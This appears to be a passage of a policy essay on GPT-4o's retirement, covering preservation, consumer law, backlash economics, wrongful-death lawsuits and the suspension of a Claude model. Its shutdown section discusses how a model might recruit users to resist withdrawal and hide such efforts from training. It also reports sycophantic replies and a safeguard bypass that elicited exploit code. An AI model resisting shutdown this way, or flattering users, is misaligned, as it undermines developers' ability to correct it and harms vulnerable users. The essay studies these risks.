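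Somebody else could also run the model. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that Anthropic hand the task to a trusted third party if it did not want the expense. Xing Ying, in *Preserve GPT-4o as Global AI Heritage*, asks governments, charities and companies to create an international fund for GPT-4o, and estimates the cost at $500 million to $1 billion a year. The subscribers who still chose GPT-4o in January 2026 brought in at most about $190 million a year at $20 a month each. Xing's estimate, if roughly right, therefore supports OpenAI's side of the argument, although the two amounts are not directly comparable because the fund would serve many more people than those subscribers. An outside host could still work for a smaller group, and its contract could let the developer end the arrangement.

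A developer that promises to store a model gives up only the freedom to delete it. If it publishes the weights, it also loses the power to withdraw the model, because other companies can keep serving it after the developer stops. Anyone can also retrain the model to behave differently. The non-commercial licence that the *Save GPT-4o* petitioners propose would let OpenAI sue a business that sold access to the model, but OpenAI could not recover the copies people had downloaded.

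*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that companies including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published an open letter on open models in July 2026. The signatories argued for open weights but conceded, according to AI News, that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

### Why OpenAI publishes some weights and not these

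OpenAI can't plausibly say it opposes open weights in general, since it signed that letter and has published weights of its own. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, while keeping back the technology behind its most advanced systems. The release came two days before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Campaigners reasonably ask why it could not release an old model too.

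Part of the reason OpenAI has published the weights of other models but not GPT-4o is preparation. Before OpenAI released its open models, its employee Johannes Heidecke said the company was testing what would happen if outsiders deliberately trained them to be harmful, The Decoder reported. A company can plan such tests for a model it intends to publish, but OpenAI built GPT-4o to run on its own computers, where it could add filters, change the instructions and watch for abuse. It could test GPT-4o now, but that would take time and money for a product it has abandoned.

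The fear of catastrophic misuse is a weaker reason for withholding GPT-4o's weights, because far more capable models are already free to download. Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, reported that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as leading American models on benchmarks in July 2026. Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI as its head of strategic futures, warned that the open approach made AI "ungovernable", though he added that he might accept the extra risk from a model at K3's level. GPT-4o is much older and weaker, so publishing its weights would do little to help someone planning a cyberattack.

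OpenAI has better grounds to worry about the people who loved the model. Anyone who ran a published copy could leave out the routing of sensitive conversations, and some companies might sell it as a companion to the vulnerable people OpenAI was trying to protect. Commercial secrecy is another reason not to publish weights, and Mowshowitz opposes publishing Claude's on that ground. Janus, who cares a great deal about preserving old models, doubts that publication would be good for them and prefers trustworthy caretakers to open release. He reports that when he discusses the subject with Opus 3, its replies bring up the possibility of corrupted versions of itself.

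OpenAI has not promised to preserve GPT-4o. Its reasons for refusing to publish the weights do not explain this, because it could store them and say so without publishing them.

### What the law gives users

Some campaigners have turned to consumer law. In March 2026 the #keep4o campaign published its *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* for paying ChatGPT users in 29 European countries. The guide relies on Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770 on contracts for digital content and services. According to the campaign's summary, the article requires a company that changes a continuing digital service to tell consumers clearly and in advance, and lets them end the contract free of charge if the change does more than minor harm to their access or use.

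On that summary, the law lets users end the contract and gives them some warning, but no right to the old version. The campaign's template letter asks OpenAI either to restore GPT-4o or to refund part of the subscription. Only the refund resembles the remedy in Article 19. A Plus subscriber paying by the month could recover at most about $20. Even refunding a month to every subscriber worldwide who still chose GPT-4o each day would be a one-time cost to OpenAI of at most about $16 million.

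Users would have to show that losing GPT-4o did more than minor harm to the service. The campaign cites 2,310 test runs in which GPT-5.2 refused 17.7% of harmless requests, compared with 4.0% for GPT-4o. An automatic system scored the answers, and the two percentages are based on 527 of them. Increased refusals are still a more promising argument than lost warmth, which would be hard to prove to a mediator and which OpenAI could answer by pointing to its tone settings.

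The campaign also relies on Altman's promises. It cites his pledge to give plenty of notice and his statement in a livestream on 28 October 2025 that there was "no plan to sunset 4o". OpenAI announced the retirement three months later. These statements may help a user argue that 15 days' notice was too short, but they give less support to a claim to a lasting right to the model, because his August promise to subscribers depended on usage.

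A complaint goes first to OpenAI's support service and then to the user's national European Consumer Centre. OpenAI's contracts with European users are with its Irish company, so the Irish centre would usually become involved. The centres mediate, and the company can decline to take part. The campaign tells users that a complaint creates a formal record whatever the result. Its guide came out only weeks after the retirement and lists no successful cases. A mediated settlement would not bind OpenAI in other cases.

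In the United States, Damore's petition urges users to complain to the Department of Justice that removing GPT-4o discriminated against disabled people. Damore relies on the Americans with Disabilities Act and on Section 508, a separate law that requires federal agencies to make their technology accessible. Section 508 seems unlikely to cover a private ChatGPT subscription. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers private businesses that serve the public, but courts disagree about how far it applies to services that exist only online.

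A disability claim could in principle achieve more than a consumer complaint, because the user would be asking for access rather than money. To win, users would probably have to show that they needed this particular model and that none of OpenAI's newer ones would meet their needs. Duchesne and Xu's survey describes many people who believe this, but it doesn't test whether they could manage with another model.

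## Whether the cause of a backlash matters

Most people who campaign to keep GPT-4o say they want it for their own reasons, such as companionship, creative work or help with a disability. Some observers suspect that the chatbot's replies encouraged them to campaign. A developer trying to withdraw a model could face the same cancellations and bad press either way, so some people who worry about AI safety argue that a backlash's effect matters more than its cause.

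### The argument from effect

The argument has four steps:

1. A developer can protect people by withdrawing a hosted model or changing how it behaves, so the power to do these things is a safety control.
2. Backlash makes the control more expensive to use, because customers cancel, newspapers criticise the company and staff spend time answering complaints.
3. The expense is the same whatever prompted the protest. A cancelled $20 subscription costs OpenAI $20 a month whether the subscriber simply loved GPT-4o or followed its suggestion to cancel.
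4. Demand that comes entirely from users can therefore weaken the control, even if the model never aimed to stay in service.

A little algebra makes the claim more precise. Let H be the harm a developer expects to prevent by withdrawing a model, V the value it would lose by no longer offering the model, and B the cost of the backlash, all in money. The developer withdraws the model if

H > V + B.

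Suppose a faulty model would cause $5 million of harm and is worth $3 million to the company. If the backlash would cost $1 million, withdrawing the model would cost the company $4 million in total, which is less than the harm, so the company withdraws it. If the backlash would cost $4 million, the total would be $7 million, so the company keeps the model. This calculation doesn't depend on why users are protesting.

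Backlash changes the decision only when H lies between V and V + B. H includes only the harm that the company would pay for or cares about. If a fault hurts people who never sue or complain, H could be small, and a modest protest might be enough to keep the model in service. For OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations, the lawsuits over users' deaths probably made H very large.

Backlash does not always make it harder for developers to retire or change a model. In April 2025, complaints about flattery pushed OpenAI to withdraw a faulty update, so protest made that change easier. The return of GPT-4o that August is also weaker evidence that backlash limits developers, because OpenAI had removed the model to simplify ChatGPT's menu and did not give up a safety measure by restoring it. But it did bring back a model with known faults because users wanted it.

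### Attachment in Japanese and English posts

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Hiroki Naito argues that users' attachment can make even safety changes politically or commercially damaging. He collected 150 public posts about GPT-4o's removal from 8 and 9 August 2025, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English. More than 90% came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. He removed spam, duplicates and posts he suspected were written by AI. He sorted the posts into six categories, and GPT-5 sorted them without seeing his choices. Naito settled the cases where the two sets of labels differed.

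Attachment appeared in 58 of the Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the English ones (38%). The odds were about six times as high in Japanese (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.1), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Only six of the 150 posts were mainly about performance.

Naito put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which may have raised the attachment figures. He also couldn't classify 24 of the English posts, often because they were memes or in-jokes, so the gap between the languages may partly reflect the difficulty of classifying jokes.

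The reported agreement between Naito and GPT-5 also looks too high. He reports 0.82 on a scale that corrects for chance, but he also says they disagreed on 27 posts, or 18%, so 82% is the share of posts on which they agreed before any correction. If GPT-5 used each category about as often as Naito did, agreement beyond chance would be around 0.70. That is still fairly good, and the difference between the languages is large enough to hold at that level of agreement.

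Naito attributes the difference to culture, citing psychological research suggesting that people in Japan tend to see themselves through their relationships, while people in Western countries put more weight on independence. He can't test this with his data, because he knew what language people wrote in but not where they lived, how old they were or how they used ChatGPT.

He limited the study to two days because OpenAI kept changing GPT-5 without announcing it, so later posts might have been reactions to a different model. That is a sensible reason, but a company deciding whether to resist a protest also needs to know how long the anger will last.

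The bigger problem is that the posts provide little evidence about safety, because GPT-4o's removal wasn't a safety measure and Naito did not ask anyone whether they would have accepted one. He also had no data on cancellations or on what the protest cost OpenAI. His conclusion about safety rests partly on a comparison with three earlier cases, including the filters that developers added to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Users complained about those filters mostly because they restricted creative work, while Replika's users reacted to its 2023 changes as the loss of a relationship. Naito rated users' attachment in each case himself.

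Two changes that companies made at least partly for safety support his conclusion better. Replika's users won back erotic roleplay after protesting, whereas ChatGPT's users failed to stop the routing of sensitive conversations. Users' attachment can therefore make a safety measure harder to maintain, but a company may keep it anyway.

If attachment does vary between countries, the most attached users in any one market can determine the size of the protest, because developers usually retire a model everywhere at once. Naito considers it unrealistic to keep separate old versions for each market. He recommends a short overlap between old and new models everywhere, and he wants companies to measure attachment before and during a release. They could, for example, track how many people use a model every day or return to it after a retirement notice. But a company would also learn from these figures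 which features keep people coming back, and it might use that knowledge to increase attachment.

### Did GPT-4o resist its own shutdown?

In autumn 2025, people interested in AI safety argued online about whether GPT-4o had in effect resisted being shut down. One claimed that it was the only model to have done so outside experiments, because its devoted users got it back after OpenAI switched it off.

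A critic objected that this confused two very different possibilities. A model might act strategically across many conversations to stay in service, or a company might train a model to flatter people, who then like it and protest when the company retires it. The critic thought GPT-4o was a case of accidental popularity, and warned that people who confused the two would lose credibility if an AI system ever did act strategically.

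The person who had made the claim mostly accepted this explanation, but replied that either way, GPT-4o had shown that a chatbot can move people to fight for its return. A later system that makes plans could do this deliberately. A system with little ability to plan might still imitate GPT-4o's story because it had learned it from its training text. People could also deliberately train such models to manipulate others.

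The reply is right that a capacity doesn't depend on anyone intending to use it. But calling it a capacity attributes to GPT-4o an outcome that depended heavily on circumstances, such as the troubled launch of GPT-5. OpenAI also restored o3 and o4-mini that week, and nobody suggests that those models resisted shutdown. The larger campaign of February 2026 failed.

Other participants described a cause between strategy and accident. A flattering model tends to support whatever its user wants, so if the user is upset about the model's retirement, it may help write petitions or suggest whom to email, without any aim of its own. One participant thought many campaign posts sounded like GPT-4o and concluded that the model had orchestrated the campaign. Another replied that upset people would naturally ask GPT-4o for advice and then post what it wrote.

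The style of a post can't show whether a chatbot prompted the complaint, because someone who asks a chatbot to polish a complaint already had one. The published studies don't help much either. Naito removed the posts he suspected an AI had written, which were the most relevant to this question. Lai did not filter out automated accounts, so her sample may contain some such posts, but she studied what people said, not how they came to write it.

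There is some evidence that GPT-4o's replies led people to act outside the chat. Mowshowitz's *AI #139*, from October 2025, quotes Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI. Ball wrote that a person clearly suffering from "llm psychosis" (a loss of touch with reality linked to chatbot use) had contacted him because GPT-4o told them to. He had heard the same from other writers. The case shows only that a chatbot's replies can prompt a vulnerable person to approach a stranger, since Ball did not say that the person wanted to save the model.

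Such cases are probably far too rare to explain the campaign. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, Scott Alexander estimates that AI-related psychosis affects between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000 each year, depending on how strict the definition is. At the higher rate, fewer than one of the people behind Wu's 6,270 #keep4o accounts would develop it in a given year. If their risk were a hundred times the average, about 63 would. These figures are rough, since Alexander calls his essay an exploration, and a chatbot can also influence people who are sane. But words like "brainwashed", which appeared in the online discussion, don't fit most of the campaigners.

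Until the last GPT-4o snapshots leave OpenAI's API, researchers could simulate users who are upset, indifferent or pleased about the model's retirement, and count how often it suggests campaigning against the retirement. If the model made such suggestions only to upset users, it would be amplifying wishes they already had. If it also made them to indifferent users, that would look more like steering. The snapshots differ from the GPT-4o that campaigners used, so OpenAI could run a better test with its own records, which show whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned saving the model. Nobody appears to have published either test.

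Asking the model whether it would encourage a campaign would be a poor test of whether it does. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that ChatGPT could explain why a chatbot should not encourage delusions, but in long conversations it still told users losing touch with reality that they were "brilliant". A model can therefore have a harmful habit without a strategy, and its answers to direct questions may not reveal the habit.

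A reader commenting on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay about chatbot personas whose users act on their behalf, applied the argument from effect to the users. The reader argued that a persona can behave as a parasite even if its users consent or act out of kindness, and compared those users to ants infected by Cordyceps, a fungus that changes an ant's behaviour in ways that help the fungus spread. The comparison helps explain what spreads, but it is much less useful for judging whether users are worse off, and a relationship that benefits both sides wouldn't normally count as parasitic.

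### How protest could select for lovable models

Another participant in the autumn discussion suggested that models might be kept or dropped according to how hard they are to withdraw, whether or not any of them tries to prevent it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose ten models each stay in service for six months, but protests lead the developer to keep two of them for another six. The eight ordinary models supply 48 model-months (a model-month is one model serving for one month), and the other two supply 24, a third of the total of 72. A fifth of the models therefore provide a third of the service solely because they were popular.

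For the trait to become more common, new models must also inherit it. Developers could pass it on by copying what users loved. Suppose that the share of lovable models among each new set of ten matches their share of service in the set before. If p is the share in one generation, the share in the next is

12p / (12p + 6(1 − p)) = 2p / (1 + p).

Over four generations, the share of lovable models would rise from one fifth to a third, a half, two thirds and then four fifths, although nobody had planned it. These fractions don't always give whole numbers of models, but they show the direction. OpenAI says GPT-4o's users influenced its later models, so developers do pass on some of what users liked.

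The real effect is likely to be much smaller, because a model-month counts the same however many people use the model. Suppose the two lovable models had only 1% of their earlier users during the extra six months. Measured by use, their share of the service would be 20.2%, barely above a fifth. GPT-4o was the default for 451 days and lasted another 190. Even if 1% of users, ten times the share OpenAI reported in January 2026, had chosen it throughout those 190 days, the extension would have added only about two days of use at its former level.

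Developers can also discourage people from using a model they have agreed to keep. In *kaiwilliams's Shortform*, the forum user kaiwilliams wrote that Plus subscribers who wanted the restored GPT-4o had to open the settings, switch on older models, find them in the menu and select GPT-4o. kaiwilliams thought OpenAI was deliberately putting people off. The description probably dates from the first few days, before OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu by default. New chats also opened with GPT-4o once someone had selected it, and OpenAI could easily have changed that if it were determined to move people away from the model.

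Developers may also retire lovable models sooner if the trait that makes them lovable causes harm. If the developer withdrew one of the two popular models after only three months because it hurt people, the pair would account for 15 of 63 model-months, or 24%. The lawsuits against OpenAI gave it a strong reason to train later models against flattery and dependence. Protest and lawsuits therefore push developers in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which will have more influence over several generations of models.

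### Where the cause matters

The argument from effect assumes that a backlash does a developer the same harm whatever caused it, but the harm depends partly on what other people believe about the cause. If OpenAI published evidence that GPT-4o had urged indifferent users to campaign for it, newspapers and regulators would probably support its withdrawal, and the protest would do the company less harm.

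Companies therefore have a reason to blame protest on attachment, as Lin accuses Altman of doing, or on manipulation. The argument from effect has an advantage because it does not depend on users being deluded. A safety team can accept that users have good reasons for wanting a model and still plan for the trouble they will cause when the company retires it.

The cause also matters because a strategic system could adapt to measures meant to soften the backlash. Suppose a company gives users three months' notice and a warmer replacement. People acting on their own wishes would probably be less angry, since they would have time to prepare and something to move to. A system trying to stay in service could use the three months to recruit more supporters and tell them the replacement was no good, so the same measures might make the backlash more damaging.

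A strategic system could also make backlash hardest to withstand when withdrawal is most urgent. Users' affection for a model doesn't automatically grow when the company discovers a dangerous fault, so B would ordinarily be roughly independent of H. But a system that detected preparations for its withdrawal might encourage more protest, making B rise with H. The developer could then no longer use past protests to predict the backlash to a withdrawal, and good behaviour in tests would be less reassuring. No public evidence suggests that GPT-4o did anything like this.

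A developer also needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If users want an old model because their work depends on it, better notice and help switching to a new one may be enough. If the model amplifies users' anger, the developer can train it to discuss its retirement neutrally and stop offering unrequested campaign material. If the model is encouraging the backlash strategically, training might not be enough because the model could learn to hide its efforts, so the developer would have more reason to restrict or suspend it while investigating. If outsiders deliberately built a manipulative model, the problem would be partly a matter for the police or regulators.

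The most important difference may be moral. If people lose something valuable when a model goes, the developer should weigh that loss for its own sake and not treat it merely as an obstacle to safety. A participant in the autumn discussion complained that people who worry about AI safety too readily assume that anyone who wants to keep a model has fallen for flattery. The participant argued that GPT-4o might have been better than GPT-5 at responding to people's feelings, and that most users might have been right to resent losing it because of harm to a few. The participant also cited a study of an older companion chatbot in which several users said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

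If a model manipulated its users into wanting to keep it, their demand would have a weaker claim. We normally give less weight to a wish produced by deception, such as a customer's desire for a medicine that a salesman has lied about. But manipulated users would still suffer when the developer retired the model. The developer could reasonably refuse to keep it for them and still owe them warning and help.

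GPT-4o's users probably had mixed motives, and the developer can't check each person's before deciding, so it usually has to weigh everyone's loss against the harm. If it discounted the wishes of everyone who might have been flattered, it would discount those of nearly all its customers.

### Ordinary customer pressure

A sceptic could say that the safety argument makes ordinary consumer protest sound strange. People protest when a company spoils or withdraws a product they like, and the company sometimes changes its mind. Platformer described users whose work routines GPT-5 had broken, and they would have complained in the same way about a change to a spreadsheet program.

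OpenAI also responded as companies normally do when customers are unhappy. Besides restoring GPT-4o, it raised usage limits for paying subscribers, which Gizmodo called "a clear peace offering", according to *Large Language Pal restored*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. Few people would worry that a supermarket had weakened its control over its shelves because a shopper persuaded it to restock a favourite biscuit.

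The sceptic could add that customers' protests often make companies behave better. Complaints helped to end ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 and led OpenAI to give users more notice of retirements. Accountability was also among the most common demands in Wu's collection. A developer that could change its models without objection would be free to make them safer, but also to make them worse to save money or fill them with advertising. Less backlash is therefore not necessarily a gain for safety.

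The February 2026 retirement supports the sceptic too. If users had weakened a safety control, it still worked six months later.

One answer is that a fault can be urgent, and six months may be a long time to leave a harmful model in service. But OpenAI did not regard GPT-4o as an emergency in August 2025, so its acceptance of the delay doesn't show what it would have done if it had. The sceptic's comparison with other products has a more general weakness, which concerns the kind of fault customers complain about.

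### Faults that users like

Customer pressure works well as a check when customers can see the fault and dislike it. A driver whose brakes are weak wants the manufacturer to fix them. Sycophancy is different because people can enjoy the fault. Willison quoted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o's replies supportive but insincere.

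Attachment could then make the fault harder to remove. A person who relies on constant approval may find an honest replacement cold and campaign for the old model. If so, the models with the most devoted defenders would tend to be those whose behaviour most needed changing. Customers may likewise defend some ordinary products, such as cigarettes and gambling machines, partly because of what makes them harmful. Governments don't usually leave the safety of those products to customer demand alone.

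Nobody has shown that sycophancy was the main reason people loved GPT-4o. Some of the qualities they praised, such as playfulness and skill at fiction, were harmless. Experiments on warmth by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that harmless and harmful traits can be hard to separate, but people who miss GPT-4o's warmth don't necessarily miss its errors.

A developer could test this by giving attached users two versions of a model that differ only in how readily they agree with false or harmful claims, without telling them which is which. If users were equally happy with the less agreeable version, the company could remove the fault without much protest. If they strongly preferred the more agreeable one, the company would know that complaints were a poor guide to safety on this point. The test should run for weeks, because the short trial before the April 2025 update misled OpenAI.

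The public rejected that update, which limits the concern because it shows that users sometimes notice flattery and object. But they objected to an extreme version and largely accepted the milder one that replaced it, so OpenAI could not rely on complaints to learn when less obvious flattery needed correcting.

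## Withdrawing a model quickly for safety reasons

In January 2026 OpenAI attributed the retirement of GPT-4o to low usage and better successors, not to safety, and promised in the same announcement to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses". A company facing lawsuits over a model has good reason not to call it dangerous, so the explanation may be incomplete. Still, the six months that user protests added to GPT-4o's availability mainly show what OpenAI does when a retirement can wait. If a model has a dangerous fault, each week of delay may hurt somebody, and the developer has to weigh that against the trouble a sudden withdrawal would cause.

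### What a developer gains by waiting

A developer that has decided to withdraw a model may save money by postponing the withdrawal, because a backlash usually costs less after a delay. Users who know the model is going can finish their work with it and try the replacement, which the developer can improve in the meantime.

Let B(t) be the cost of the backlash if the developer withdraws the model after t weeks, c the weekly cost of serving the model, and h the harm the model does each week. The developer expects to answer for only part of that harm, through lawsuits, fines or its own conscience. Call that share a, a number between 0 and 1. Waiting one more week pays while

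B(t) − B(t + 1) > c + ah.

The left side is how much cheaper the backlash gets during the week, and the right side is what the week costs the developer.

As an illustration, suppose that an immediate withdrawal would cause a backlash costing $10 million, and that this cost falls by a fifth each week:

| Weeks waited | Cost of backlash ($ million) | Saved by waiting another week ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
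| 0 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 6.40 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 5.12 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 2.62 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 2.10 | 0.42 |

Suppose also that the model costs $100,000 a week to serve and does $1.4 million of harm a week. A developer that must pay for all the harm pays $1.5 million for each week of delay. It withdraws the model after two weeks, because waiting a third week would save only $1.28 million. A developer that must pay for a quarter of the harm pays $450,000 a week and waits seven weeks.

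The five extra weeks leave the second developer about $2 million better off but add $7 million of harm, of which other people bear $5.25 million. With these numbers, the first developer would withdraw the model immediately if it did more than $1.9 million of harm a week, and the second only if it did more than $7.6 million.

A developer may also remove a harmless model too quickly, because it doesn't bear all the distress and lost work that a sudden withdrawal causes users. OpenAI arguably did this in August 2025.

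The calculation assumes that backlash will do less damage if the developer waits, but this may not hold if protesters use the delay to organise. Posting under #keep4o peaked around the February retirement, half a year after the first removal, although far fewer people were using GPT-4o by then. Waiting also has no benefit when users dislike the fault, as they did with the flattering update of April 2025.

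A developer that relied on complaints would also see protest over withdrawing a model long before it saw evidence of harm from keeping it. Sam Altman agreed to restore GPT-4o about a day after OpenAI removed it. Eighteen days later, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's death, and some families have taken much longer to sue.

OpenAI may have better information in its own records. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes the Raines' claim that OpenAI's automatic checks flagged 377 of their son Adam's messages for self-harm. The rate allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. If that is right, OpenAI could have counted such warnings across all its users before anyone sued.

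A developer can also reduce h without withdrawing the model. OpenAI tried this in September 2025, when it began sending sensitive conversations to other models. Such a measure makes waiting more reasonable if it works, but the developer can also use it as an excuse to wait if nobody checks whether it works.

### What GPT-4o's remaining users were worth

By a rough estimate from public figures, OpenAI risked losing at most about 1% of its annualised revenue by retiring GPT-4o in February 2026. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) applied OpenAI's figure of 0.1% to ChatGPT's reported 800 million weekly users, which gives about 800,000 people. If all of them paid $20 a month and all of them left, OpenAI would lose $192 million a year. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, roughly its latest monthly revenue multiplied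 by twelve, passed $20 billion in 2025.

The actual loss was probably much smaller. OpenAI's percentage is for daily use, so applying it to weekly users may overstate the number of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez instead applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people, whose subscriptions would be worth $24 million a year. Many of them would also have kept paying, and OpenAI would have saved the cost of serving those who left.

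Other omissions make the estimate too low. If one in twenty of the 800,000 paid $200 a month for the Pro plan, the total would rise to about $278 million. A daily count also misses most occasional users, some of whom may have cared about GPT-4o as much as daily users did.

The estimate also leaves out the effects on reputation, investors and staff. A business that never used GPT-4o might hesitate to build a product on OpenAI's models after seeing one disappear. Investors might read a public revolt as a sign that growth is slowing, and employees who deal with complaints have less time to work on new models. None of these effects has a published figure, and any of them could cost more than the lost subscriptions.

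The weekly amount is more useful for an urgent withdrawal. If the same people would cancel whenever OpenAI withdrew the model, delaying by a week would earn it at most another $3.7 million in subscriptions, or less than $500,000 on Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate. One successful lawsuit over a death could cost more than either amount.

These figures describe an old model that few people still chose. Until August 2025, GPT-4o was the default for nearly everyone who used ChatGPT. A company that found a dangerous fault in its current default would risk far more than 1% of its revenue by withdrawing it, but would also expose far more people to the fault by keeping it.

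### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

How much of the harm OpenAI is held responsible for may depend on a group of cases in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the order that consolidated twelve of them in one court. By June 2026 there were at least 18, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents several of the families, filed three more in October.

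The plaintiffs mostly claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to flatter people and make them emotionally dependent, released it without enough testing, and failed to warn users. Of seven suits filed on one day in November 2025, four involved suicides and three involved people who survived delusions or breakdowns, according to The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*.

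No court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o caused any of this harm. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that coordinating the cases does not address their merits. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a suit on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, to continue. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that the judge decided only that this suit differed enough from one on behalf of his mother for both to go ahead.

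The families' chat logs are stronger evidence than memories of what a chatbot said, but lawyers choose which extracts to quote. Also, among hundreds of thousands of users, some would die by suicide in any six months, whichever chatbot they used.

Most of the deaths with known dates happened before August 2025, so keeping GPT-4o after the protest can't have contributed to them. Adam Raine died in April. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) reports that Sam Nelson, who had asked ChatGPT about combining drugs, died of an overdose in May. Tech Justice Law gives 2 June as the date of Amaurie Lacey's death, and Alice Carrier died on 2 July. Police found Soelberg and his mother dead on 5 August, two days before OpenAI first removed the model.

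Two deaths occurred during the extra six months. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, had treated GPT-4o as a confidant. According to Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026), transcripts in his mother's lawsuit show him welcoming the model back on 12 August 2025 and GPT-4o replying that its replacement "didn't love you the way I do". Gordon had raised the subject and the chatbot did not ask him to campaign for it, but its reply encouraged him to prefer it to its successor.

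His mother alleges that ChatGPT later described death as peaceful. In a conversation that began on 8 October and ran to 289 pages, it referred him to a suicide hotline once. Police found him dead on 2 November. CBS News gives a slightly different interval between his last messages and the discovery of his body, but by either account he died during the reprieve.

OpenAI never restored GPT-4o for free users, so Gordon was presumably a subscriber who would have been talking to GPT-5 that autumn if OpenAI had ignored the protest. His mother's lawyers attribute the October replies to GPT-4o. But OpenAI had begun routing sensitive messages to other models by then, so some of the replies may have come from those models. OpenAI's records would show which model wrote each reply.

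Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Her parents allege that the model gave her a plan to stop taking her seizure medication over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026) adds that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, by the New York Times's count. The plan began in January, so OpenAI announced the model's retirement while she was following it.

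Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that OpenAI called Wan's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. She could use that version only because OpenAI had brought it back.

It is harder to know whether a newer model would have treated either of them differently. In tests by Keeman and Keeman, GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis, which suggests that keeping GPT-4o available could have mattered for Gordon. GPT-4o was better at leaving medical decisions to professionals, so the tests give no reason to think that a newer model would have been safer for Wan. But each test conversation had ten messages, while Wan and ChatGPT exchanged more than 270,000.

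If the families are right, these two deaths are among the consequences of keeping GPT-4o, as are any others that lawsuits haven't brought to light. Tech Justice Law's October announcement gives no date for the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose parents are also suing.

OpenAI may never have to pay that cost. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists several unsettled questions, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and product liability law traditionally covers only products. Courts must also decide whether the chatbot's replies are protected speech, and whether a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post applies to them. If OpenAI wins on these points, it will be liable for less of the harm and have a stronger incentive to postpone an urgent withdrawal.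 The plaintiffs have one advantage in California, where the law bars a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, because the United States government ordered it to restrict access. Fortune (2026) reports that a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived just after 5 p.m. that day. The letter required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic then turned both models off for everyone.

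The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found that they could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it later tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Fortune (2026) reported earlier that, according to David Sacks, formerly the administration's adviser on AI, the administration first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model voluntarily, and he refused. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* gives the same order of events and adds that the government had Fable 5 blocked within hours of its export control order.

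The refusal seems to have come from a disagreement about risk rather than fear of customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the weakness was minor and that applying the same recall standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It also mentioned that the model served hundreds of millions of people. In the calculation above, Anthropic thought h was close to zero and the government thought it was large, so they would have disagreed even if no user had minded losing the model.

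Users don't appear to have organised anything like #Keep4o. Willison (2026) introduced news of the order with "Well this is nuts", and Anthropic apologised to its customers. People had only three days to become attached to the model, they could still use every other Claude model, and Anthropic itself objected to the order. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of how users would react to suddenly losing a model they had relied on for a year.

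Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days, with slightly stricter safeguards. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the Amazon technique, and this works in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Users had already complained that the safeguards were too broad, so this was a small loss, and they seem to have accepted it when the model returned.

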